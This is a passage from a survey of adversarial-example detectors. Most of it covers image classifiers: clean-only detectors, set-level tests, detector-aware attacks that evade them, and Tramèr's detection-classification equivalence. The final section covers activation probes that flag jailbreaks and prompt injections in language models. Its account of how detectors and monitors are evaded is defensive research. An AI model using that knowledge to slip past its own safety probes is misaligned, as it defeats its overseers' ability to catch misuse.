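The main tests of Layer Regression covered seven attacks on six classifiers, three convolutional and three transformers. Its average AUROC was 0.982 on ImageNet and 0.970 on CIFAR-100. The best of seven other defences, which compares the classifier's output with that of a separate vision-language model, averaged 0.893 and 0.765. None of these other defences uses the protected network's hidden activations, so the comparison doesn't show whether predicting layers works better than another way of modelling those activations,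 such as a Gaussian mixture.

Mumcu and Yilmaz also varied the perturbation budget of PGD and BIM from 0.01 to 0.3. Detection got slightly worse at 0.01 and better above the usual 0.03. For clean test images, they used only those that the classifier labelled correctly. This probably reduced false alarms, since misclassified clean images caused many of the false alarms in Katzir and Elovici's tests. They left testing against attackers who know about the detector to future work.

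### Predicting early layers from the last one

The detector of Yun and colleagues, from 2025, makes its predictions in the opposite direction. They assume that an attack causes a large shift at only a few layers, while the activations elsewhere change little. For each hidden layer k from some starting point onwards, a small network trained on clean images reconstructs that layer's activations from those of the last hidden layer L. This gives one error eₖ per layer, and the recovery score is

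RT = (ln(L − 1) − H(p)) · ln(average error)

Here p is the softmax of the errors and H(p) is its entropy. With four reconstructed layers, equal errors give the maximum entropy, ln 4, and the first factor is zero. If one layer has nearly all the error, the entropy is close to zero and the factor is about 1.39. The score therefore gives more weight to errors concentrated in a few layers.

This can't reveal a shift in the class scores themselves, because no later layer exists from which to reconstruct them. A second test covers that case. It applies up to six learned transformations to the image, trained on clean images to disturb the hidden layers while leaving the prediction alone. For each one it computes

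ln(H · Δℓ) − ln(Δz)

where H is the entropy of the original prediction, Δℓ measures how far the transformed image's class probabilities are from certainty in the original label, and Δz is the average change in the hidden layers. The logit score, LT, is the average over the transformations. It is high when a small internal change goes with an unstable prediction, as one would expect of an image that an attack has pushed just across a boundary.

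The method combines the two scores by converting each score's percentile among clean images to the corresponding standard normal value, then adding the squares. An input at the 97.5th percentile on one test and the median on the other gets 1.96² + 0, or about 3.8. If the two scores were independent, 5% of clean inputs would have a combined score above 6.0.

The next table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet. The perturbation budget was 0.05 (about 13/255) for FGSM and 0.02 (about 5/255) for PGD.

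| Attack | Recovery test | Logit test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| PGD | 0.969 | 0.986 | 0.994 |
| CW | 1.000 | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| AutoAttack | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Square Attack | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.960 |

On ImageNet, the combined score reached 0.976 for FGSM and 1.000 for PGD but only 0.912 for CW, slightly below either test alone.

The results only partly support the assumption. FGSM, CW and AutoAttack produced sharp peaks in the errors at particular layers, but PGD and Square Attack produced smooth profiles much like those of clean images. Yun and colleagues explain the smooth profiles by saying that these two attacks mainly shift the class scores. But every successful attack changes the class scores, so this explanation would make the assumption hard to disprove with any attack.

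An attacker who knows the detector still gets past it most of the time. The attack at 8/255 that failed on 33.7% of CIFAR-10 images was optimized to pass both tests. When Yun and colleagues dropped one test from its objective, it failed on only about 17%. They interpret this as evidence that passing one test makes the other harder to pass. It also means that their full attack was not the strongest available, and that the detector resists attack on at most about 17% of images at this budget, still slightly more than the 13.8% they report for BEYOND.

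### Tightening the clean clusters

*Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) presents U-CAN, which tries to narrow the normal range so that fewer attacks fit inside it. U-CAN keeps the classifier frozen and adds a small block at each chosen layer. The block reduces the feature maps to a short vector and scales it to length 1, which places every image on the surface of a sphere. Training, again on clean images only, gives each class a centre on that sphere using ArcFace, a loss borrowed from face recognition.

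ArcFace scores an image by the cosine of the angle θ between its vector and each class centre, but for the correct class it uses cos(θ + m) instead of cos θ. With a margin m of 0.5 radians, an image that lies 0.6 radians from its own centre is scored as if it were 1.1 radians away. To keep the loss low, the block has to pull images closer to their centre than correct classification requires, which leaves gaps between the classes.

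The new vectors then go to an existing detector. Deep Neural Rejection (DNR) was the better of two options. It trains a support vector machine on each of several layers and another to combine their outputs, and it rejects inputs for which the layers' results disagree. Mizrahi and colleagues tested U-CAN with DNR on three data sets and three classifiers, using L-infinity budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. The combination's F1 score averaged 95.3% on PGD, 88.5% on CW and 86.6% on AutoAttack. Doubling the budget changed these averages by less than half a point. Over all the tests, DNR averaged 78.3% on the original activations and 90.1% with U-CAN.

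These F1 scores look better than they are, because a detector that flags every input as adversarial scores 66.7% on a balanced test set. Many of the weaker detectors' scores are within half a percentage point of 66.7%. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, U-CAN with DNR scored 73.4% against AutoAttack at 8/255. Against an attack that imitates the hidden activations of a wrong class, it averaged 70.0% over all data sets and classifiers, which is only slightly better than flagging every input.

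### Where attack results still enter the design

All four detectors learn their main parameters from clean inputs. Whether attacks influenced anything else differs from one to the next.

| Detector | Layers and settings | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| I-defender | Fully connected layers, because convolutional activations depend on position | Set on clean training images |
| Layer Regression | Compared by AUROC on PGD and PIF | A percentile of clean errors |
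| U-CAN | Layers chosen by how well they separate classes on clean validation images | Chosen to maximise F1 on each attack |
| Yun and colleagues' detector | Compared by AUROC on the five test attacks | Fixed false positive rate in the detector-aware test |

I-defender comes closest to the ideal of using only clean inputs, although Zheng and Hong don't report how they chose the number of Gaussians. Layer Regression departs from it most clearly, because the layers that scored best in the DeiT comparison were used for the main CIFAR-100 results. The PGD and PIF scores are the same in both, at 0.867 and 0.972. With layers 8, 13 and 17, which the designers used for DeiT on ImageNet, those scores would have been 0.12 and 0.23 lower, respectively.

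U-CAN uses attacks only in the last step, when the threshold is set. Mizrahi and colleagues chose a new threshold for every combination of detector, attack, budget, classifier and data set. An operator has to pick one threshold before knowing the attack, so the published F1 scores are upper limits. The same is true of the rival detectors' scores, so the comparison is still fair.

Yun and colleagues found that using the same starting layer for both tests, instead of the best layer for each, lowered the combined AUROC by about one percentage point on average and by 3.6 points at worst. Reducing the depth of the reconstruction networks from five layers to two raised the recovery test's AUROC by 11 points on Square Attack but lowered it by 2 points on PGD, so a designer who had only PGD to test on would have chosen the deeper networks.

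So a detector can overfit to an attack it never trained on if people choose its settings by how well it detects that attack. The effect is probably much smaller than that of fitting hundreds of weights to an attack, but in the DeiT comparison it was as large as many of the transfer losses measured for supervised detectors.

### Do the recent methods hold up better?

A detector that uses no attacks at any stage has a transfer gap of zero by construction, because its score on an attack does not depend on which attacks the designer has seen. Its scores vary across attacks only because some are harder to detect than others. Scores on "unseen" attacks therefore mean little unless the attacks differ from one another.

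The seven attacks used to test Layer Regression are similar. BIM, PGD and APGD are closely related, and PIF, VMI, VNI and ANDA are refinements that help the adversarial examples fool other networks as well. ANDA was the hardest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.846 on one transformer. Mumcu and Yilmaz also tested a less similar attack on video classifiers, a flickering attack that changes the colours of whole frames. Layer Regression scored 0.89 and 0.92 on it, compared with 0.99 and 0.95 on a video version of PGD. These results are decent, but they come from only two classifiers.

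The three attacks used to test U-CAN are more similar than their names suggest. AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, so most of its examples against an ordinary classifier probably come from APGD, a variant of PGD. Even so, the average F1 score fell by almost nine points between PGD and AutoAttack, with the threshold chosen separately for each.

The strongest evidence comes from Yun and colleagues. They tested their detector on attacks including CW and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and compared it with supervised detectors on the same attacks. One supervised detector, LNG, builds a graph of an input's neighbours in activation space. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC on PGD was 0.914 when its training included the attack and 0.631 when it didn't. On AutoAttack, the figures were 0.840 and 0.585. The clean-only detector scored 0.994 on PGD and 1.000 on AutoAttack. Tuning the starting layer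 doesn't explain an advantage this large.

The evidence for these detectors covers a limited range of attacks. Yun and colleagues, the Layer Regression paper and the U-CAN paper report no results for DeepFool or EAD, on which many supervised detectors did badly. They also don't score a detector on several attacked versions of the same image, which MEAD does. The results show that the recent methods can handle the common gradient attacks without training on them. It is unknown whether they would also catch the smallest changes that fool a classifier, but Layer Regression's drop in performance at a budget of 0.01 suggests that these would be harder to detect.

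### Testing a set of inputs together

A defender who can wait for several inputs to arrive can instead test whether the whole set looks clean, which is easier. Suppose an attack shifts each input's score by half a standard deviation. A threshold with a 5% false positive rate would catch only 13% of such inputs one at a time. The average of 50 scores varies much less, so a test on that average would detect the same shift 97% of the time. Results on sets are therefore not comparable with those of detectors that judge single inputs.

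Carlini and Wagner tried an early test based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average positions of two sets of inputs after a mathematical transformation. The test could not distinguish 100 adversarial examples made with their CW attack from clean MNIST images, and it failed on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 examples.

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, apply the idea to the classifier's last hidden layer and replace the average with two measures of spread. The first is the variance of a set:

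V = average of k(h, h) − average of k(h, h′)

The function k is 1 for identical activation vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the second average runs over all pairs of different inputs. If the pairs in a clean reference set have an average similarity of 0.8, its variance is 0.2. If the pairs in the new set average 0.6, its variance is 0.4. The statistic is the squared difference between the two variances, 0.04. Because the difference is squared, a set packed too tightly is as suspicious as one too spread out. This partly addresses the kernel-density counterexample, where a high density counted as a sign of a clean input.

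The second measure adds random noise to each input many times, records how the activations vary, and compares these patterns between the two sets. USAD combines both measures, giving less weight to the information they share.

To set the threshold, the test pools the new inputs with the reference set, shuffles them into two sets of the original sizes, and recomputes the statistic, repeating this many times. It raises an alarm if the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled values. If the new inputs come from the same distribution as the reference set, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, whatever that distribution is. This calculation doesn't depend on any particular attack, but the choice of statistic was guided by attacks, since Zhou and colleagues turned to variance after seeing that it separated clean and adversarial sets where MMD did not.

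With PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, USAD flagged every set of ten adversarial images, while the best earlier MMD method for single statistics flagged 29%. With sets of 50, it flagged nearly every set from FGSM, BIM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack at budgets of 4/255 and above. When an attacker tried to minimise the statistic, USAD still flagged 82% of sets of ten and all sets of 30 or more. The variance measure on its own flagged only 19% of the sets of ten.

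Mixing in clean images weakens the signal. USAD flagged 90% of the sets when 20 of 50 images were adversarial, but only 35% when 10 of 50 were. The variance measure alone flagged 78% in the second case, so the part of USAD that helps against a detector-aware attacker reduces sensitivity when few images are adversarial. An alarm also doesn't identify the adversarial inputs, and a harmless change in the incoming images can trigger one. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose using USAD as a monitor and running a detector on single inputs once a set looks suspicious. An attacker who needs only one image to get through and sends it among thousands of ordinary ones would be unlikely to trigger the monitor.

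## Why detectors fail to carry over to new attacks

Researchers have offered four main explanations for poor transfer. A detector may learn patterns specific to one attack method, or quirks of one data set. Attackers with different goals may also move examples to different regions, and fitting the seen attack more closely may make a detector worse on others. All four could be true at once, but the evidence is uneven. Carlini and Wagner traced one quirk of MNIST to its cause, and Granese and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker's goal changes. Several groups have shown that attack methods leave distinguishable marks, but not that detectors depend on those marks. The claim that a closer fit hurts transfer is so far an interpretation of experiments done for other purposes.

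### Patterns peculiar to one attack

Metzen and colleagues drew on a geometric account from Tanay and Griffin to suggest why a detector can recognise such tiny changes. In this account, the boundary between two classes runs close to the manifold of natural images and nearly parallel to it, so a short step off the manifold can cross the boundary. A detector could catch such steps by learning which directions lead from natural images to nearby boundaries.

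A detector can learn those directions only if the attack uses them consistently. Many different small changes to the same image can fool a classifier, and an attack that produced one of them haphazardly would be hard to detect. Metzen and colleagues concluded from their detectors' success that the attacks they tested produce changes in a regular way. They suggested that transfer depends mainly on whether different attacks generate their changes consistently.

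To test whether attacks differ, Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) trained networks to identify which attack produced an adversarial example. In *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, they used photographs from ten ImageNet classes and ran FGSM, L-infinity PGD, L2 PGD and Square Attack at four budgets each, plus an attack that pastes a patch onto the image. A ResNet that received only the perturbation, without the image, identified the correct one of these 17 combinations of method and budget 99.4% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. PGD and Square Attack therefore produce different perturbations even under the same limit.

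An FGSM attack's budget is easy to determine from the perturbation because FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly ε. But a detector has no access to the original image, so it can't compute the perturbation exactly. When Nicholson and Emanuele estimated it by subtracting a JPEG-compressed copy of the attacked image, accuracy fell to about 85%.

Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues ran a similar test in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples* (2021), using PGD, DeepFool, two versions of CW and a patch attack, with clean images as a sixth class. On CIFAR-10, a network that received only the image was 57.5% accurate and recognised 12% of the clean images. Adding the true perturbation as an input raised its accuracy to 94.2%. An estimate of the perturbation, from a second network trained to rebuild the clean image, worked equally well. On Tiny ImageNet, which has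 200 image classes, accuracy was 85.5% with the estimate and 95.7% with the true perturbation.

Souri and colleagues also estimated how much each of a classifier's weights contributed to its wrong labels. The parts of the network responsible differed between attacks, even on average over thousands of images. These differences are closer to what an activation-based detector would pick up than patterns in the pixels are. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021) reports that a classifier can also recognise an attack's settings and the architecture of the network used to create the examples. *PRAT* (2023) builds on the same idea with more than 180,000 examples from 13 attacks.

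These experiments show that the marks exist, but a network trained to name attacks has to learn the differences between them. A detector only has to separate attacked images from clean ones, so it could use a trace that all attacks share. Wójcik and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a random forest on measurements from autoencoders at several layers and checked which layers it relied on. An early layer mattered most for FGSM, and the last layers mattered most for the other attacks. FGSM examples left the normal range early, but DeepFool, CW and PGD examples stayed inside it for several layers. A detector fitted on FGSM may therefore learn to rely on layers where DeepFool leaves little trace. This would explain why using all the layers improved NNIF's results on FGSM but worsened them on unseen attacks.

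The same autoencoders also provide evidence that different attacks leave a shared trace. Wójcik and colleagues tested a version fitted only on clean data, whose final step is an isolation forest, a method that flags points that are easy to separate from the rest. On average over three data sets and two networks, the AUROC on CW was 0.914 for the version fitted on FGSM and 0.754 for the clean-only version, which suggests that training on FGSM taught the detector more than the peculiarities of that attack. The averages were 0.792 and 0.749 on DeepFool, and 0.948 and 0.930 on BIM. The version fitted on FGSM also used more measurements from each autoencoder, so training on FGSM may not account for the whole improvement.

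Training on FGSM could also worsen detection of other attacks. On SVHN with a ResNet, the clean-only version scored 0.894 on DeepFool, while the version fitted on FGSM scored 0.757. The detector seems to learn both patterns that attacks share and patterns specific to FGSM, in a mix that varies with the network and the data.

Detectors trained on closely related attacks can perform differently on the same unseen attack. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* reports a macro-F1 of 84.4% on TIPIM after training on FGSM, 89.0% after training on BIM, and about 94% after training on two other FGSM variants.

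### Accidents of the data set

The black borders of MNIST images explain why a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel, which applies principal component analysis to the pixels, worked on that data set but not on CIFAR-10. The detector's premise is that adversarial images have unusually large values along the last components, the directions in which clean images vary least. To test this, Carlini and Wagner computed the average size of each component j over N images:

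S(j) = (1/N) Σᵢ |PCA(xᵢ)ⱼ|

On MNIST, clean images and CW examples had similar values on the first principal components but very different values on the last, as Hendrycks and Gimpel had found. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are almost always zero because each digit is centred on a larger grid. The last components, which are the directions of least variation, are therefore concentrated on those pixels. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images, so even a faint grey on the border stands out.

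The detector had learned a property of MNIST that does not hold for adversarial examples in general. It uses pixels, but a detector built on hidden-layer activations could have the same problem if some units almost never respond to clean images.

The border effect would probably make detectors seem to transfer between attacks better than they do. Most attacks that are allowed to change every pixel will disturb the border, so a detector that checks the border would catch many attacks it had never seen. It would miss an attack that altered only a few pixels of the digit itself, and it would fail on other data sets. A cross-attack test on MNIST alone might therefore not reveal the problem.

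Other detectors also behave differently on MNIST, though the reasons are less certain. Kernel density worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it failed even against an attacker who didn't know about it. Carlini and Wagner believe this is because the method acts much like a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and earlier work had found that a similar classifier resists attacks on MNIST. In the MEAD benchmark, MagNet's average AUROC on L1 attacks with the usual cross-entropy objective was 0.98 on MNIST but 0.50 on CIFAR-10. Kernel density combined with uncertainty did better on CIFAR-10 (0.70) than on MNIST (0.60), so MNIST is not easier for every detector.

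Quirks of a data set can explain why a detector fails on images from a different data set. They are a weaker explanation for most drops in performance on new attacks, because in those tests the detector is fitted and scored on the same data set. To explain such a drop, a quirk would have to show up under one attack but not another.

### Attackers with different goals

An attack that raises the usual cross-entropy loss tries to make the true class as unlikely as possible. An attack that raises Gini impurity tries to make the classifier as unsure as possible. If qₖ is the probability that the classifier gives to class k, and y is the true class, the two objectives are

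cross-entropy: −ln q_y

Gini impurity: 1 − √(Σₖ qₖ²)

When a classifier gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5, the cross-entropy is 0.69 and the Gini impurity is at its maximum of 0.29. When the true class has a probability of only 0.01, cross-entropy rises to 4.6 but Gini impurity falls to 0.01. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy therefore pushes an example deep into the wrong class, while one that maximizes Gini impurity leaves it near the boundary.

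Granese and colleagues illustrated this with a two-dimensional example. They drew 300 points around (1, 1) and 300 around (−1, −1), both with a standard deviation of 1, and trained a classifier with one hidden layer on 70% of them. They then attacked the remaining points with PGD, using each objective in turn, and fitted a support vector machine to separate clean points from attacked ones. The table gives the detector's accuracy.

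| Trained on | Tested on cross-entropy | Tested on Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71% | 62% |
| Gini impurity | 63% | 87% |
| Both | 66.3% | 79.8% |

The detector trained on cross-entropy examples transferred worse than the one trained on Gini impurity examples, when each is compared with the detector trained on the examples being tested. On the Gini examples, the cross-entropy detector scored 25 points less than the Gini detector. On the cross-entropy examples, the Gini detector scored only 8 points less than the cross-entropy detector. The Gini detector only seems to transfer worse because the examples it was trained on were easier to detect.

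Training on both objectives recovered most of the 25-point loss but less than half of the 8-point loss. Only 180 of the original data points were available for fitting and testing the detectors, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The attacks' different budgets may also account for some of the losses.

The attacker's goal also greatly affected how well some detectors worked on real images. On CIFAR-10, at the largest budget in each norm, the share of clean images that feature squeezing wrongly flagged when set to catch 95% of attacks was 42 to 64 percentage points higher for Gini attacks than for attacks based on KL divergence. Granese and colleagues explain that detectors fitted only to clean images can mistake examples near the class boundary for natural ones.

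But position relative to the boundary can't be the whole explanation. Compared with attacks that had other objectives, LID detected Gini attacks best under L1 budgets but worst under L-infinity budgets, where its average AUROC was 0.713, versus 0.757 to 0.820 for the other objectives. MagNet's scores hardly depended on the objective. On MNIST, feature squeezing detected L1 attacks about equally well whatever their objective.

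Attacks with the same goal, such as FGSM and PGD, can also leave examples in different places. Wójcik and colleagues tested both attacks on Roth and colleagues' odds test, a detector that adds random noise to an input and measures how the class scores change. Its AUROC, averaged over three data sets and two networks, was 0.972 on PGD and 0.490 on FGSM. The odds test was not fitted to either attack, so the difference must come from where the attacks leave their examples, not from overfitting to PGD.

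### The cost of a closer fit

Wójcik and colleagues suggested a trade-off after comparing their autoencoder detector with the Mahalanobis detector. Karkar and colleagues, who retrained a classifier to make detection easier, suggested a possible mechanism: retraining reduces the variation among the measurements for the seen attack, which leaves the detector less prepared for other attacks.

A detector trained on one attack could set its threshold too high to catch another. Suppose clean images score between 0 and 1 on some measurement, and FGSM examples score between 9 and 10. Any threshold between 1 and 9 separates them, and a decision tree would usually choose the midpoint, 5. The tree would then miss DeepFool examples that score 3. If the FGSM examples were more varied, with scores between 2 and 10, the midpoint would be 1.5 and the tree would catch the DeepFool examples too.

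This would explain why the transport detector got better at detecting BIM, a close relative of FGSM, and worse at detecting DeepFool and CW. But the same retraining improved the Mahalanobis detector against unseen attacks on two of the three data sets, so it doesn't always harm transfer.

The evidence from Wójcik and colleagues is also mixed. Their autoencoder detector scored higher than the Mahalanobis detector on FGSM in all six combinations of data set and network, but never by more than 0.0023 in AUROC, because both were almost perfect. A difference that small can hardly explain transfer losses of 0.1 or more. When both detectors were fitted on FGSM and tested on BIM, DeepFool and CW, the autoencoder detector still did better in 8 of 18 comparisons.

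A detector that is more accurate on the attack it was fitted on can also be more accurate on a new one. On Tiny ImageNet, the transport detector of Karkar and colleagues was 95.4% accurate on FGSM, compared with 81.1% for Mahalanobis. When both were fitted on FGSM and tested on AutoAttack, the transport detector was 77.0% accurate and Mahalanobis 60.4%.

The clearest support for a trade-off between fitting the seen attack and detecting unseen ones comes from NNIF on CIFAR-10, but adding layers to NNIF changed both which measurements the detector used and how closely it could fit them. A direct test would keep the measurements fixed, vary only how closely the detector fits the seen attack, and score each version on unseen attacks.

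### From a perfect detector to a classifier

These four explanations concern particular detectors, and a better design might avoid the problems. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) instead considers what it would mean to build a detector that no perturbation within a given budget could evade.

Tramèr treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x within a distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Requiring a correct label for x rules out a system that rejects everything. A classifier that can't reject is robust on x within a given distance only if it labels every image within that distance correctly.

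The theorem says that if a system with rejection is robust within ε on some share of images, it can be turned into a classifier without rejection that is robust within ε/2 on at least the same share. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the system on the input. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search every image within ε/2 of the input for one that the system accepts, and return that image's label.
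3. If there is no such image, guess a label at random.

Suppose the system is robust within ε on a clean image x, and an attacker changes x to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the system accepts x̂, the label it gives is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.

If the system rejects x̂, the search in step 2 will always find something, because the clean image x is itself within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find some other image x′ first, but that image is also safe. It lies within ε/2 of x̂, which lies within ε/2 of x, so by the triangle inequality

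d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The system is robust at that distance, so if it accepts x′, it must label x′ correctly. The new classifier therefore labels x̂ correctly in every case, which proves the theorem.

Suppose a paper reports 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with detection at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. An attacker changes a pixel from 100 to 104, and the system rejects the image. A classifier built on this system then searches values from 100 to 108 for that pixel, all within 8 of the original, and does the same for every other pixel. The system correctly labels any image it accepts in this search. The paper's result therefore implies that a classifier with no option to reject can reach 90% robust accuracy at 4/255.

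When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data had a robust accuracy of about 79% at a perturbation budget of 4/255. A claim of 90% at that budget would have been a major advance, and researchers would have scrutinized it closely. They might not have given the equivalent claim about a detector at 8/255 the same scrutiny. A more recent detector should be compared with the best classifier available when the detector was published.

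The same result holds for error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to messages so that a receiver can cope with noise. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many, by choosing the valid message closest to the one received. Here the clean image corresponds to the valid message, and the attack corresponds to the noise.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust within ε/2 into a detector that is robust within ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any image within ε/2 of it. To evade this detector, an attacker would need an image within ε of the original for which the classifier gives the same wrong label to every image within ε/2. But the point halfway between that image and the original is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier labels it correctly. The detector also rejects some clean images, so its accuracy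 on them is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

### What the search costs

The classifier in the theorem is far too slow to use. With a budget of 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine settings, so there are up to 9³⁰⁷² (about 10²⁹³¹) images to search. An optimiser could search faster, but it wouldn't be guaranteed to find an accepted image.

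Tramèr argues that even a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy would be surprising, because nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness. Existing methods can already reach 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but do worse on new images, which suggests that lack of data limits them more than lack of computing power. The classifier in the theorem needs no more training data than the detector, and it uses its extra computation only after training. This argument rests on current evidence and is not part of the proof, so a new way to turn computation into robustness would weaken it.

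### What published detectors implied

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Most papers did not report robust accuracy with detection, so he estimated a lower limit from their other results:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + FNR + classifier's error on clean images)

On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 4, one detector had a false positive rate (FPR) of 20%, a false negative rate (FNR, the share of adversarial inputs it misses) of at most 19% and a clean error of 5%. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% at half that budget, whereas the best known classifier had 10%.

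The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier well beyond the state of the art, though none of the papers claimed such an advance. The table compares some of these detectors with the best classifiers of the time.

| Detector | Data set and budget | Robust accuracy with detection, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Kernel density with uncertainty | CIFAR-10, L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
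| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Odds test | CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

The odds test is one of the two exceptions. Its lower figure shows only that its reported results were plausible, not that it resists attack.

Many of these papers report tests against fixed attacks only, and Tramèr treated their results as estimates of worst-case performance. The theorem doesn't contradict a claim to detect only FGSM and CW, because that claim doesn't cover other perturbations. The comparison shows how much stronger the claim becomes when a reader takes success on a few attacks as success on all of them.

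Certified defences allow a fairer comparison because their mathematical guarantees cover every perturbation within the budget. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier guaranteed 39% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector guaranteed 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. These results are close to the theorem's prediction that adding the option to reject inputs roughly doubles the budget a system can withstand, but does little more.

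### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst perturbation within a budget, so it doesn't rule out transfer between two named attacks. FGSM and DeepFool each produce one altered version of an image. A detector fitted on FGSM could catch every DeepFool example and still miss some other image within the same distance of the original. It would then fail the theorem's condition, so its success on DeepFool would not imply a robust classifier.

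The theorem explains why passing many tests on named attacks can't guarantee that a detector will catch unseen ones, but not why a particular detector loses accuracy between FGSM and DeepFool. MEAD's joint score comes closer to measuring the worst case because a detector must catch every successful adversarial version of an image. But its largest group has only 13 attacks, which produce a tiny sample of the images within the perturbation budget.

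Limits on how robust a classifier can be also apply to detectors facing perturbations twice as large. Earlier work showed that, for some tasks, a classifier has to give up robustness to one type of perturbation to gain robustness to another. Tramèr notes that detectors must then face a similar trade-off. On such a task, no choice of training attacks could produce a detector that withstands every perturbation of both types. This does not establish whether image data sets such as CIFAR-10 impose the same limit on detectors.

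The proof also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. Patch attacks are usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, which does not satisfy it, so the theorem doesn't apply to patches measured this way. It is an open question whether a faster version of the construction exists, though Tramèr considers one unlikely.

### Attackers who know about the detector

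Many published detectors, including some that looked reliable in ordinary tests, have failed against attackers who knew about the detector and took it into account. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (October 2026) and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) both include such attackers in their evaluations.

Training against these attackers can help. When Metzen and colleagues did this, their detector's accuracy on such attacks rose from near chance to above 70%. They generated new attacks throughout training, so the examples changed as the detector did. Training was stable in practice, although the detector could have kept forgetting earlier attacks as it learned new ones.

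Metzen and colleagues give two possible reasons for the improvement. The new detector may leave fewer images that fool both networks, or those images may be so scattered that a gradient-based search rarely finds them. In the second case, a better search could undo much of the gain. The test can't distinguish between these explanations because it used the same kind of attack as the training.

The improvement is plausible by Tramèr's measure. An accuracy of 70% on a balanced set means that the FPR and FNR add up to 60%. Adding the classifier's clean error of 8.7% gives an estimated robust accuracy with detection of at least 31% at a budget of 1/255. This implies a classifier with the same accuracy at half that budget, which is far less robust than classifiers that had reached 79% at 4/255.

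Karkar and colleagues report a smaller drop in detection for their transport detector. An attacker who learned only whether each input was flagged turned 6.8% of the detected adversarial examples into undetected ones, compared with 12.9% for the Mahalanobis detector. An attacker who knew which measurements the transport detector used did so for 14%, leaving a detection rate of about 85%. These figures apply only to the two attacks they tried, and a stronger attack could lower the detection rate further.

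## Detectors on the activations of language models

Developers use probes on a language model's activations to detect three kinds of unwanted input. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make the model break its rules, for example by hiding a forbidden request inside a story. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads for its user, such as an email or a web page. A plain harmful request is stated openly. Because the model computes its activations anyway, a probe adds almost no computation.

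Text attacks usually have no perturbation budget. An attacker instead varies the jailbreak family, the wording, the language, the prompt length or the number of turns in the conversation.

### From tokens to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes one activation vector per token. A linear probe gives token s the score zₛ = w·aₛ + b, where aₛ is the token's vector at the chosen layer. As with probes on image classifiers, training fits w and b to labelled examples, which here are prompts.

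The detector must then pool the token scores into one score for the whole prompt. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of doing this. The table shows the results of five of them for a prompt whose four tokens score −1, −1, 4 and −1.

| Pooling | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Use only the final score | −1 |
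| Mean | Average all scores | 0.25 |
| Maximum | Take the highest score | 4 |
| Rolling mean | Take the highest average over neighbouring tokens, here two | 1.5 |
| Attention | Weight each score by a learned measure of relevance, here 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1 | 2.5 |

Using the last token can work because its vector draws on all the tokens before it, but in these tests it did consistently worse than attention or the mean.

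Designers usually choose the layer by validation on the training data, but many layers may score about equally well. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found validation scores near 1.0 at most layers, so they considered the layers within 0.005 of the best score and took the one closest to the middle. The best token to read can also depend on the attack. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, found that reading the last token of the user's message, instead of the last token of the template before the model's reply, raised detection of one set of email injections from 29% to 71% but lowered detection of the harmful requests in HarmBench from 65% to 43%.

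As with image detectors, a designer can set the threshold on harmless inputs alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different rule used at Google DeepMind, which chooses the threshold that minimises a weighted average of error rates. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. This rule needs examples of attacks, so the threshold itself can be fitted to them.

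### Longer prompts and more turns

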